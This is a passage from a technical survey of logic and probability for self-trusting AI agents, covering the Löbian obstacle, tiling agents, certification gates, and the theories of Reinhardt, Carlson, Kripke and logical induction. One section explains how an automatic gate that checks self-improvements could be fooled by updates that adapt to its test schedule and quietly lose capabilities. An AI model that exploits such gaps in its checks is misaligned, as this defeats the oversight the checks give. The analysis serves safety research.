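Critics reply that the assumption has to appear somewhere in the agent's design. If it is an axiom, the agent now has a stronger theory, "T, and T is sound". It can trust a successor that uses T, but not one that also has the additional axiom, so this repeats the step from T₀ to T₁. If it is not an axiom, an agent that acts only on proofs cannot use it. The defenders answer that the successor only has to supply proofs in T, which the agent can accept whatever else the successor believes. This works if the successor is a theorem prover that reports back, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's successor acts on its own, before anyone checks its proofs. One of the critics later conceded that they had insisted too stubbornly on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable.

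A designer could also put the assumption into the rule for action. The rule would then allow the robot to switch on any successor that provably follows the same rule with the same theory, without proving that the goal will be achieved. If T is true and switching on a robot breaks nothing, the rule is safe for the goal of not breaking blocks, since no robot in the line ever breaks one. But it doesn't guarantee that a block is delivered, because each robot may just switch on the next one forever. It also gives the robot no way to approve a successor with a better theory.

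### Expected utility instead of proof

Demski and colleagues drop the requirement of proof. Their agents maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. They cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They define trust as one agent not preferring to modify another, and say a design "tiles" if an agent with that design trusts its later self. The designs they study are versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

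One version chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. If a plan's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for any plan that involves self-modification, another plan leads to the same behaviour without it. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything, so the agent never has to rely on its future reasoning.

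Another version chooses an action only for the situation at hand. Suppose a robot is thinking of rewiring itself so that tomorrow it will put a block on the left shelf. The proof that it has no reason to do so goes roughly as follows:

1. Rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire and then choosing the left shelf tomorrow anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an action today and an action tomorrow.
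3. The best combination is worth no more than the best action today that involves no rewiring, together with whatever action for tomorrow the robot's own calculation of the best combination would select.
4. The robot is certain that its usual decision rule will select the same action tomorrow, and that it will follow this rule. So it loses nothing by leaving tomorrow's choice open.

The robot does not have to know which shelf it will choose, so this result satisfies the Vingean principle. But the third step assumes that the robot already knows how valuable the choice will be, or overestimates it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They also assume that a self-modification can change only one later decision. And the robot has to calculate expectations about its own expectations, which raises problems of self-reference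 that they leave to other work on probability. The theorem shows only that the robot does not strictly prefer to modify itself. It may still be indifferent, so a designer who wants a safeguard to last would need more than this theorem.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption behind the third step. If the robot's estimate falls short by ε, it prefers self-modification by at most ε. For an agent that learns from repeated choices among finitely many actions, the average shortfall tends to zero under some further assumptions, which in the main version include that the agent's choices in the two situations are statistically independent. An average that tends to zero still allows occasional large mistakes, and a single mistaken self-modification may do lasting harm. As Demski and colleagues point out, an agent cannot learn from experience whether a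 permanent change to itself was a good one, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

### Can any test certify an improvement?

A robot could also leave the decision about a successor to an automatic test. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a "gate", a program that takes the current agent and a proposed replacement and always halts with "accept" or "reject". In their simplest example, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. They prove that no gate accepts exactly the replacements that score higher than the current agent.

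The proof is another diagonal construction. Start with an agent whose score is 0. For any gate, one can write a replacement program that runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a program that is no improvement or rejects one that is. A randomized gate that errs at most a third of the time cannot exist either. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome program harder to write, but the program still exists. Even the weaker task of finding some improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one is impossible.

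A gate can avoid accepting bad changes if it is allowed to reject some good ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility. If its proof system is sound, it never accepts a change for the worse. But Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. A program can list every improvement that a given proof system can prove, but no program can list every real improvement, because it would have to recognise every agent that scores 0, including those that run forever. A stratified robot that approves only successors with lower theories is also a cautious gate, and the Löbian obstacle is one reason it rejects some good successors.

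These impossibility results no longer hold if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps and the number of proposals is limited. The gate can then run every candidate. The program that does the opposite of the gate's decision is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the gate first, which takes more steps than the limit.

The time-limited score can still be a poor guide to how many tasks an agent can solve. Suppose an agent can solve all ten tasks in a set, but too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes it fast enough at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, its measured score has risen to 5, but the number of tasks it can solve has fallen to 5. The gate was right about the measured score every time, and no program in the example refers to itself. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal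 the loss. It is an open question how quickly losses can build up between those tests if whatever proposes the updates adapts to the schedule.

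## Can one belief operator do the work of many levels?

An agent with a separate belief symbol for each level never trusts the level at which it is reasoning. If it instead had a single knowledge operator K that had no index and could apply to any sentence, it could accept "if I know p, then p" for every p. Logicians have found consistent theories of this kind. To prove consistency, they add levels to the operator, check the theory from the lowest level up, and then remove the levels.

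### Reinhardt's question

Epistemic Arithmetic, which Stewart Shapiro introduced in 1985, is the language of ordinary arithmetic with the operator K added. K can also go in front of a formula with a variable, so "K(x is even)" means that the agent knows of the number x that it is even. In the 1980s William Reinhardt used this language to ask what a truthful machine can know about itself. A machine here is a mechanical knower, meaning that some program can list everything it knows. The machine satisfies closure, positive introspection, the soundness schema and the axioms of arithmetic, and it knows all logical truths. It also knows each of these principles, so it knows that it is truthful.

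These assumptions are consistent, as one can check by deleting every K. Reinhardt then added the claim that the agent is a machine. For each formula φ(x), the claim is

∃e ∀x (K φ(x) ↔ program e prints x)

which means that some program prints exactly the numbers x for which the agent knows φ(x). Deleting the K's no longer proves consistency. Let D(x) mean "program x never prints the number x". Without K, the claim about D is that some program e prints exactly the numbers x for which D(x) is true. Then e would print e if and only if it never did.

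There are two ways to add that the agent knows it is a machine:

- ∃e K ∀x (K φ(x) ↔ program e prints x)
- K ∃e ∀x (K φ(x) ↔ program e prints x)

Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, paraphrases the first as "I am a Turing machine and I know which one", where a Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a program. The second, which Reinhardt called the strong mechanistic thesis, requires only that the agent know there is such a program, just as one can know that someone moved a block without knowing who.

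The first version contradicts the other assumptions. This is Reinhardt's result that no mechanical knower can totally endorse itself, and the formula D shows why. Let e be a program that prints exactly the numbers x for which the machine knows D(x).

1. Suppose e prints e. Then the machine knows D(e), so D(e) is true and e never prints e. This is a contradiction, so e never prints e, and D(e) is true.
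2. Since e does not print e, the machine does not know D(e).
3. If the machine knows that e is the program in question, it can go through step 1 itself, because it knows that whatever it knows is true. It then knows D(e), which contradicts step 2.

A machine that satisfies only the second version cannot take step 3. It can still follow steps 1 and 2, whichever program e is. It concludes that there is a number e such that D(e) is true but the machine does not know D(e). So it knows that it is missing a truth of arithmetic, but not which one. Reinhardt conjectured that this position is consistent, and Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000.

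The result bears on an old argument, made by John Lucas in 1961 and Roger Penrose in 1989, that Gödel's incompleteness theorems show the mind is not a machine. Gödel claimed only that either the mind can prove more mathematics than any machine, or there are mathematical truths that the mind can never prove. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) considers only the mathematical output of an idealised mind. He argues that Gödel's claim is provable in a natural framework for knowledge, provability and truth. But by Reinhardt's and Carlson's results, the same framework cannot prove that the mind is not a machine. A mind that knows it is truthful may still be a machine, as long as it does not know which one. Koellner leaves Penrose's later argument, from 1994, to a second paper.

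### Splitting the operator

Let T be the theory with all of Reinhardt's assumptions, including the strong mechanistic thesis. On the intended reading, K φ is true when T proves φ. T is consistent if all its axioms are true on this reading.

The soundness schema K φ → φ is the hard part, because it is true for every φ only if everything T proves is true, which is what we are trying to show. Even the single instance K(1=0) → 1=0 requires T to be consistent. The typed theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … did not have this problem, because the truth of each theory was settled before the next one referred to it.

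Carlson's proof creates such an order where there was none. It replaces K with operators K^α, read "known after time α", where α is an ordinal. Let U be a version of T whose axioms have these indices, and let U∩α be the axioms of U whose indices are all below α. Then K^α φ is true when U∩α proves φ. A later time allows more axioms, so the agent knows more. As with typed belief, the indices have to fall from each operator to those inside it. Positive introspection becomes

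K^α φ → K^β K^α φ, for β greater than α

Alexander explains that β cannot equal α because the axioms in U∩α do not mention K^α, so they generally cannot prove that the agent knows something after time α.

The soundness schema becomes K^α φ → φ, where every index in φ is below α. We can now check it from the bottom up. If everything in U∩α is true, then whatever the agent knows after time α is true, so this axiom is true too.

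Erasing the indices from a true theory could make it false, because K^1 and K^5 may apply to different sentences and a single K would have to stand for both. Carlson therefore needs places where the levels agree. He finds this agreement, called collapse, at the multiples of ε₀, the first ordinal above ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. If all the indices in φ are below ε₀·n, the agent knows φ after time ε₀·n exactly when it knows φ after time ε₀·(n+1).

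### Stratifiers and collapse

Alexander (2018), in *Fast-collapsing theories*, proves a weaker result in which the levels already agree at ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on. The proof uses only elementary steps and ordinals below ω·ω, the first ordinal above every ω·n for finite n.

Its main tool is the stratifier, a rule for putting indices on a sentence that has none. Choose an infinite set X of ordinals. Then work from the inside out, giving each K the smallest index in X that does not already occur inside its scope. If X consists of ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on, the sentence

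K(1=0) → K K(1=0)

becomes

K^ω(1=0) → K^(ω·2) K^ω(1=0)

The first and last K have only "1=0" in their scope, so both get the index ω. The middle K has K^ω in its scope, so it gets the next index, ω·2. If X is 0, 1, 2 and so on, the same sentence becomes K^0(1=0) → K^1 K^0(1=0). This inside-out numbering makes explicit the unwritten levels of des Rivières and Levesque's regular sentences.

Applying every stratifier to every axiom of T gives a theory called T⁺. This theory is uniform, which means that replacing the indices in an axiom with any others in the same order gives another axiom. For example, a uniform theory that contains K^1 K^0(1=0) also contains K^β K^α(1=0) whenever α is less than β.

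Collapse follows from uniformity. Suppose a proof in T⁺ ends in a sentence whose only index is 3, and its axioms have the indices 3, 7, ω and ω·2+5. Replacing ω with 8 and ω·2+5 with 9 throughout keeps the indices in the same order, so the altered axioms also belong to T⁺. The proof is still valid, because each K^α is just another symbol in the logic, and it still ends in the same sentence, but all its indices are now finite. So if the agent ever knows a sentence with only finite indices, the agent knows that sentence after time ω.

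The same argument works at every multiple of ω, because any finite number of additional indices fits below ω·n. It fails at 10, because a proof with twelve different indices does not fit below 10.

The rest of the argument goes back from T⁺ to T:

1. Checking T⁺ from the bottom up shows that all its axioms are true.
2. By collapse, K^(ω·n) φ is true exactly when T⁺ as a whole proves φ, if the indices in φ are all below ω·n.
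3. T⁺ proves a sentence with indices added by a stratifier exactly when T proves the original sentence.
4. So if a stratifier uses only multiples of ω, the sentence it produces is true exactly when the original is true with K read as "T proves". The axioms of T are therefore true.

Alexander's theorem applies to any truthful machine whose other axioms are "generic". Such a machine can learn that it is truthful and remain truthful. Roughly, "generic" means the axioms stay true at every level, whatever further axioms a program might add. "I am some machine" is generic because a program can still list the enlarged theory, but "My program is number 50" is not, because an additional axiom can change which program lists the machine's knowledge.

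The single operator still cannot express general statements such as "everything I know is true". Adding a truth predicate that covers sentences about knowledge would make them expressible, but it would also bring back Perlis's version of the knower paradox.

### The price of the shorter proof

Alexander's version keeps the whole soundness schema, the only principle for which Carlson needed such large ordinals. Instead, it weakens what the machine knows about its own reasoning.

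One casualty is closure, K(φ → ψ) → (K φ → K ψ). Suppose φ contains one K and ψ contains none. A stratifier that uses 0, 1, 2 and so on turns closure into

K^1(φ⁺ → ψ) → (K^1 φ⁺ → K^0 ψ)

where φ⁺ is φ with the index 0 on its K. This would mean that if the agent works out a plain fact after time 1, by reflecting on what it knew after time 0, then it already knew that fact after time 0. There is no general reason why it should have. Paseau's escape from Fitch's paradox relied on the same gap between knowing a fact at level 1 and knowing it at level 0.

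Alexander's machine therefore knows closure only for cases where K is nested no deeper in φ than in ψ. Unrestricted closure still holds for the machine, because its knowledge consists of the theorems of a theory, but the machine need not know this.

Alexander also drops positive introspection, whose usual proof depends on known closure. If the machine derives φ from some axioms, it knows the axioms and knows that φ follows from them, but it needs closure to conclude that it knows φ. The machine still knows its axioms, knows that it knows them, and so on, because the theory includes these sentences separately. Alexander also adds logically valid formulas with particular numbers in place of their variables, because the weaker theory may not be able to derive them as Carlson's can.

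Carlson's original proof keeps closure and positive introspection in full. This requires the theory with indices to have axioms stating which levels agree, so moving the indices down must preserve the pattern of agreement as well as the order. The finite numbers do not allow this, but Carlson had shown in earlier work that the multiples of ε₀ do, because every finite pattern that occurs above one of them has a copy below it.

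### Knowing the program instead

A machine can instead know exactly which program it is, without knowing that it is truthful. *A machine that knows its own code* constructs such a machine. For each number n, let Σ(n) be a theory with arithmetic, closure, positive introspection and the axiom "program n lists what I know". Σ(n) also includes the statement that the machine knows each of these axioms. For most n, the axiom about the program is false. Program n might, for example, print only even numbers.

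The construction needs an n for which program n lists the theorems of Σ(n). Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that one exists. For any mechanical way of turning programs into programs, some program does exactly what its transformed version does. Here the transformation turns program n into one that lists the theorems of Σ(n). Programmers can use the same theorem to write a program that prints its own text.

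For the right n, all the axioms are true, so everything the machine knows is true, but the machine doesn't know this. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* describes this arrangement by dividing axioms into global ones, which the agent knows, and local ones, which are true but may not be known to the agent. Necessitation applies only to proofs that use no local axioms. If the soundness schema is local, the knower's proof fails at line 6.

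This construction needs no ordinals. The machine's own theory does not contain the soundness schema, so we can check its axioms without first knowing that all its theorems are true. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) contains an early version of the result.

| What a truthful machine knows about itself | Is it possible? |
|---|---|
| That it is truthful, and which program it is | No, as Reinhardt showed |
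| That it is truthful, and that it is some program | Yes, as Carlson showed |
| Which program it is, but not that it is truthful | Yes, as Alexander showed |

A machine that knows its own program can express "I know x" in arithmetic as "program n prints x", so it can form diagonal sentences about its own knowledge. It also knows closure and positive introspection, and together these are all that Löb's proof requires. It can therefore accept "if I know p, then p" only when it already knows p. Carlson's machine accepts that conditional for every p, but it cannot form the sentence λ about its own knowledge because it does not know which program is its own.

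The warehouse robots needed to know both a successor's program and that the successor was truthful. In Alexander's families of theories, each of which trusts those below it, many machines can have such knowledge of one another. There are two possible arrangements:

- Every machine knows the exact program of every machine, including its own, and knows that the machines below it are truthful.
- Every machine knows that it and those below it are truthful. It knows the exact programs of those below it, and it knows that every machine has some program.

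In the proof for the second arrangement, only a machine's operator for its own knowledge gets indices. The machine's axioms specify the exact programs of the machines below it, and these axioms could become false if indices changed what those machines know.

A robot in the second arrangement trusts its own reasoning, which the robots with typed theories could not do. But that trust still would not let it approve an exact copy of itself. It could read the copy's program, but it would not know that the program lists the robot's own knowledge.

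### Truths that no program can list

None of these machines has the complete overview of its own ignorance that negative introspection requires. A result from 2026 by Cantone, Omodeo and Savino, in *Recursive Self-Identification at the Σ1/Π1 Boundary*, puts this limit in a more general form. It concerns any knowledge predicate K for which

- a program can list the sentences that K accepts,
- all of those sentences are true, and
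- K accepts every true sentence in some chosen class.

Cantone and colleagues call this combination recursive self-identification. The name is a little misleading, because K need not accept anything about itself, and they assume neither closure nor introspection. Within the class, K must accept all the true sentences and no others.

They prove that, if a program can check which sentences belong to the class, such a K exists exactly when a program can list the true ones. The standard classes depend on how a sentence's quantifiers alternate, not on levels of belief. The examples below are about warehouses that a computer could simulate.

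| Class | Form | Example | Can K accept every true sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | There is a t such that … | A block breaks some day | Yes |
| Π₁ | For every t, … | No block ever breaks | No |
| Σ₂ | There is an s such that for every t, … | After some day, no block ever breaks | No |

A true Σ₁ sentence has a witness, such as the day the block breaks, and a program can find it by running the simulation long enough. Even Robinson arithmetic proves every true Σ₁ sentence.

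For Π₁, the obstacle is again a diagonal sentence, G, which amounts to "K does not accept this sentence". G has the Π₁ form because it means that the program for K never prints G. As in the first five lines of the knower's proof, G is true and K does not accept it, so K does not accept every true Π₁ sentence. Cantone and colleagues show that this result is equivalent to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem for theories that prove only truths.

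The diagonal sentence does not have exactly the form of a Σ₂ sentence, so the proof for Σ₂ instead uses the known fact that no program can list the true sentences. Every more complex class of either kind also fails.

The general theorem has a short proof. A program that lists what K accepts can discard everything outside the class, which leaves a list of the true sentences in the class. Conversely, any such list defines a suitable K. Cantone and colleagues say that the theorem's role is to organise known results. A class can also pass the test trivially. A class with only one sentence always passes, however complex that sentence is.

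The boundary between Σ₁ and Π₁ also separates the two kinds of introspection. For a machine that knows its program, "I know p" means that the program prints p at some point, which is a Σ₁ sentence. "I do not know p" means that the program never prints p, which is a Π₁ sentence. The machine can know every true sentence of the first kind, but not every true sentence of the second.

Carlson's machine does not know its own program, but it still cannot have negative introspection, for the same reason as the typed theories. If it did, the program that lists the machine's knowledge would also reveal everything the machine does not know, and no program can list that.

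## What do the alternatives to levels gain and give up?

Carlson's machine has a single knowledge operator but cannot form diagonal sentences about its own knowledge. A program that stores its beliefs as text can form them. If its beliefs have no levels, it has to give up truth values for some sentences, one of the principles of belief, or exact knowledge of its own beliefs.

### Sentences without a truth value

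Kripke's 1975 theory has one truth predicate that applies to any sentence, including those that contain it, and avoids the liar paradox by leaving some sentences neither true nor false. Kripke suggested that the method might also work for belief predicates if one starts from possible situations, though he saw considerable philosophical difficulties in treating belief that way. According to Nicolai and Stern, Halbach and Philip Welch worked out such a construction for necessity in 2009. Applied to belief, its rules are:

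- B p is true if p is true in every situation that the agent considers possible.
- B p is false if p is false in at least one of those situations.
- Otherwise, B p has no truth value.

Kripke handles "not", "or" and "every" mainly with rules that Stephen Kleene devised for expressions that may be undefined. "Not p" has no value if p has none. "p or q" is true if either half is true, even if the other has no value, and false if both are false. A claim about every x is true if all its instances are true, and false if at least one is false.

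The construction starts with no sentence of the form B p having a truth value, then assigns values in stages. Suppose an agent considers two situations possible, and would consider the same two possible in either one. It is raining (r) in both, but the aisle is clear (a) in only one.

| Stage | Examples of sentences that get a truth value |
|---|---|
| 0 | r and a, each in both situations |
| 1 | B r is true, B a is false |
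| 2 | B B r is true, B ¬B a is true |
| 3 | B B B r is true |

Later stages never change a value already assigned, because the rules never make a sentence true or false on the grounds that some sentence lacks a value. The stages continue through ω and further ordinals until one adds no new values. Kripke calls the result a fixed point. At the fixed point, the agent believes exactly those sentences that are true in every situation it considers possible, including sentences about its own beliefs.

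A sentence's stage is like a level that nobody has to choose in advance. Suppose the planner and the inspector each write that everything in the other's log is false, and only the inspector has made true entries about blocks. The planner's sweeping entry becomes false at stage 1, so the inspector's becomes true at stage 2. If neither log has a true entry about blocks, the two sweeping entries never get a truth value. Kripke also shows how to recover Tarski's finite levels inside the fixed point. For example, "true₁" can mean "true, and does not contain the word 'true'".

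The diagonal sentence δ, "I do not believe this sentence", has no value at stage 0. B δ could get a value at the next stage only if δ already had one in some situation, so δ never gets one. For this agent, no other assignment could give δ a value either. If δ were true in one of the two situations, B δ would be false there, so δ would have to be false in one of them. But where δ is false, B δ is true, so δ would have to be true in both situations, including the one where it is false. "I believe this sentence" also has no value in the fixed point built from the bottom, but other fixed points make it true or false.

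An agent of this kind can trust its own reasoning about ordinary matters. Suppose it has an elder brother in one of the two situations and not in the other. It does not believe that it has an elder brother, and it knows this, so it believes "if I believe I have an elder brother, then I have one". Löb's theorem does not force it to believe that it has one, because the sentence λ that Löb's proof needs has no truth value in the situation with no brother.

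The agent loses some ordinary logic in exchange. "δ or not δ" has no truth value, and neither does "if δ, then δ". Kripke mentions an alternative from Bas van Fraassen, which counts a sentence as true if ordinary logic makes it true under every way of filling in the missing truth values. "δ or not δ" is then true, even though neither half is.

Gaps also limit general claims. The agent can express "none of my beliefs is mistaken" in one sentence, which a stratified agent cannot do. But under Kleene's rules that sentence is never true, because one of its instances, "if I believe δ, then δ is true", has no value. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) makes the broader complaint that in languages with gaps, many properties of interest become undefined along with the pathological cases, and no predicate in the language can test whether a sentence is undefined.

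A machine also could not carry out the whole construction. If the base language is arithmetic, the stages run up to the first ordinal that no program can describe, and no program can list the sentences that end up true.

### The view from outside

The agent does not come to believe δ at any stage, so it seems right to say that the agent does not believe δ. But this is what δ means, and δ has no truth value. The remark is true only in the metalanguage a theorist uses to describe the construction. Kripke admitted this about the liar sentence, writing that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us".

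"Closing off" the predicate removes the gaps by making B false of every sentence that it is not true of. Then ¬B δ is true, and so is δ. All of ordinary logic holds again, but B is now false of δ, which is true. If the agent follows this argument and accepts δ, a second belief predicate is needed to describe its new belief. Stratification gives the same result for the knower's sentence κ, which the agent does not believe at level n but does believe at level n + 1.

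Kripke replies that a fixed point can still model English as people speak it before they reflect on how the construction works. That is a reasonable defence of a theory of ordinary speech, but it is less useful for designing an introspective agent, because such an agent is meant to reflect on how it formed its beliefs.

### Weaker principles

Ahrenbach keeps ordinary logic and weakens the principles instead. Both of his logics have an operator K for knowledge and an operator B for belief, with these principles:

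- Closure holds for K and for B.
- K p → p.
- ¬B ⊥.
- K p → B p.
- Necessitation holds for K.

The first logic adds B p → ¬B ¬K p, which means that whoever believes p does not believe that they don't know it. The second has the weaker principle B p → ¬K ¬K p. Neither logic includes positive or negative introspection, for knowledge or for belief.

Without positive introspection, line 4 of Löb's proof is unjustified. To show that Löb's theorem fails for belief, Ahrenbach describes an agent that considers only one situation possible. In that situation, p is false and the agent would still consider only that situation possible. The agent therefore believes "if I believe p, then p" without believing p. But δ cannot exist in this one-situation model, for the same reason λ could not. The model shows that the theorem fails in a language without diagonal sentences, but Ahrenbach wanted a logic for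 agents that can reason about such sentences.

Dropping positive introspection does not avoid the knower paradox. Suppose κ ↔ ¬K κ is a theorem (line 1). In both logics, line 2 is an instance of K p → p, lines 3 to 5 use only propositional logic, and line 6 follows by necessitation. Both logics are therefore inconsistent with this theorem.

One might hope to save the logics by allowing diagonal sentences about belief but not about knowledge. Ahrenbach's introduction uses δ as its example of a sentence that a reflective agent should be able to handle. But δ also produces a contradiction, through the principles that connect the two operators:

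| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | δ ↔ ¬B δ | diagonal sentence |
| 2 | K δ → B δ | knowledge implies belief |
| 3 | K δ → ¬δ | from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | K δ → δ | knowledge implies truth |
| 5 | ¬K δ | from 3 and 4 |
| 6 | K ¬K δ | from 5 by necessitation |
| 7 | B δ → ¬K ¬K δ | extra principle of the second logic |
| 8 | ¬B δ | from 6 and 7 |
| 9 | δ | from 1 and 8 |
| 10 | K δ | from 9 by necessitation |
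| 11 | ⊥ | from 5 and 10 |

The first logic proves everything that the second does, so it is inconsistent with δ too.

The belief operator B can be kept without contradiction if one removes knowledge and requires only closure, consistency and necessitation for B. One model has two situations, in each of which the agent considers only the other possible. If δ is true in the first and false in the second, then δ ↔ ¬B δ holds in both. However, this agent has poor self-knowledge. In the first situation it does not believe δ, but it believes that it does.

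This agent cannot have general self-trust either, even though it has given up introspection. If belief in the soundness schema, B(B p → p), were an axiom for every p, the logic would prove B δ, as in Thomason's argument, and therefore ¬δ. By necessitation, the agent would then believe both δ and ¬δ, which violates consistency.

Ahrenbach also considers keeping introspection and giving up K p → p as a general principle. The logician Raymond Smullyan called such agents modest, because they accept "if I believe p, then p is true" only when they already believe p. Löb's theorem is harmless to them and can even be useful. Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. Each program can read the other's code, and cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. If there is a proof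 that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, this implies that such a proof exists, so they do cooperate. Ahrenbach thinks these agents belong to mathematics, and is unwilling to give up the principle that knowledge is true when modeling agents that deal with the world outside it.

### "My probability for this sentence is below 30%"

Using probabilities does not remove the problem by itself. Christiano's post *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* considers an agent that believes it is perfectly calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of the claims it gives a probability of 0.8 are true. The agent would then believe that whatever it is certain of is true, and by Löb's theorem it would become certain of every claim. Christiano wondered whether the agent could avoid this by believing only that its calibration was within 0.01 of perfect.

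Let P(p) be the agent's probability for p, and let θ be the diagonal sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 0.3". If the agent always knows its probabilities exactly, no value of P(θ) is consistent. If P(θ) is below 0.3, the agent knows this and is certain that θ is true, so P(θ) must be 1. If P(θ) is 0.3 or more, the agent is certain that θ is false, so P(θ) must be 0.

In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász weakened the requirement slightly. Their reflection principle covers every sentence p and all rational numbers a and b:

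if a < P(p) < b, then P(a < P(p) < b) = 1

If the agent's probability for rain is 0.8, the agent is certain that this probability lies between 0.799 and 0.801, and likewise for any narrower interval around 0.8. But it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.8.

Under this principle, P(θ) must be 0.3. Any other value would lie in an interval entirely on one side of 0.3, and the agent would be certain which side. Every interval around 0.3 itself extends to both sides, so the agent can remain uncertain. Yudkowsky announced the result in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, where he describes the agent as assigning about a 30% chance that its probability is a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is a tiny bit over.

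We can see why a consistent assignment exists by considering θ alone. We guess a value for its probability, then ask which values the agent could give θ if it were certain that the probability lies in every interval around the guess.

| Guess | Values the agent could give θ |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Only 1 |
| 0.3 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| 0.4 | Only 0 |

The guess 0.3 is the only one that falls among the values it permits. If the agent had to know its probability exactly, a guess of 0.3 would permit only 0, so no guess would do so.

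The full proof does this for all sentences at once. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains that the proof considers every assignment that obeys the laws of probability and gives probability 1 to the theorems of some base theory. Each assignment, taken as a guess, permits a set of assignments. These sets satisfy the conditions of Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which guarantees that at least one guess permits itself. One condition is that assignments permitted throughout a converging series of guesses must still be permitted at its limit, which is why the principle uses intervals instead of exact values.

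The proof gives no method for computing the assignment, and no program can compute it if the base theory contains arithmetic. The assignment gives probability 1 to every sentence the theory proves and 0 to every sentence it refutes. A program that could approximate these probabilities could therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is known to be impossible.

The small inexactness can also make the agent certain of something false. Let G be the sentence "I am not certain of this sentence". If P(G) were below 1, the agent would be certain of that, and so of G. P(G) is therefore 1, which makes G false. An outside observer can see that G is false, but the agent cannot, because it cannot tell a probability of 1 from one that is infinitely close to it.

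For the same reason, the agent cannot be certain that it obeys the reflection principle in general, even though it does. If it were, and were also certain that its probabilities obey the usual laws, it could follow the argument about G and become certain that P(G) is 1. It would then be certain that G is false, even though it is already certain that G is true.

Yudkowsky did not claim that the result removed the Löbian obstacle for agents that build successors. A commenter on the announcement found that the reflection principle permits bad decisions. Let H be "my probability for this sentence is below 0.1". One option pays 10 if H is false and nothing if it is true, and the other always pays 5. The principle makes P(H) equal to 0.1, so the first option is worth 9 on average. But an agent that is certain it will take the second option can still give H a probability above 0.5 when it supposes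 that it takes the first. It then values the first option at less than 5 and takes the second. The principle does not prevent this because it need not hold under a supposition with probability zero.

A theory can also combine probability with gaps. According to Nicolai and Stern, Catrin Campbell-Moore represents an agent's attitude by a set of probability assignments, so a sentence like θ can have no definite probability. Her thesis, *Self-referential probability* (2016), suggests that the agent should not bet according to its probabilities in these cases. Her *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* restates introspection with a truth predicate, so that if it is true that my probability for p is at least 0.8, I am certain that my probability for p is at least 0.8. This requires nothing when the statement about the probability has no truth value. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*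 (2022) instead keeps ordinary logic for a single probability predicate that can apply to sentences about itself.

### Learning about one's own probabilities

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a computable algorithm that revises its probabilities every day and treats them as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.3 means traders can buy or sell a share for 30 cents. The traders are simple programs that specify what to buy and sell at each possible set of prices. The algorithm is a logical inductor, which means no trader with a limit on its possible losses can make unlimited profits from these prices.

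Each day, the algorithm combines a growing collection of traders into one large trader, giving each a budget that limits its losses. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true, so the daily gains total at most one dollar. Such prices always exist because a small change in price must cause only a small change in what a trader buys.

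Traders can also exploit an algorithm's mistakes about its own probabilities. Suppose that every day a robot running the algorithm considers the sentence "today my probability that the aisle is clear is above 0.7". If it kept misjudging these sentences, a trader could profit by checking the price for the aisle and betting accordingly. So the robot learns to give each day's sentence a probability near 1 when its probability for the aisle is clearly above 0.7, and near 0 when it is clearly below. The margin that counts as "clearly" shrinks towards zero over time.

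For the self-referential case, let θₙ be "on day n, my probability for this sentence is below 0.3". A share in θₙ pays a dollar if its price on day n is below 30 cents and nothing otherwise, so traders want to buy below 30 cents and sell at or above it. Because their trades cannot jump as the price changes, the price settles where they have almost nothing to gain by buying or selling. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it approaches 30 cents as n grows.

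Each θₙ is either true or false, and after day n anyone can check which by computing that day's price precisely enough. The proportion of true sentences keeps returning to values near 30%, and no simple trading program can find a pattern to exploit. The sentences have no level index. The date in θₙ does not serve as one, because θₙ is about its own probability on the same day that the algorithm has to set it.

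A logical inductor also comes to trust its later probabilities. Roughly, if the robot supposes that next week it will be more than 95% sure that a shelf will hold, it now assigns a probability of at least 0.95 to the shelf holding. Such trust would be a mistake for some self-referential sentences, such as "next week, my probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If next week's probability is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so a robot that supposes this should not defer to its later self. If the robot supposes only that the probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns the sentence a probability of about 0.5. The self-trust theorem therefore uses a condition whose weight increases gradually around the threshold.

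The robot's trust in its mathematics is also limited. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable bound on proof length, a logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic becomes nearly certain that no proof within that bound reaches a contradiction, even if the bound grows extremely fast as the inductor runs. But the probability it assigns to Peano arithmetic being consistent, with no bound on proof length, never approaches 1.

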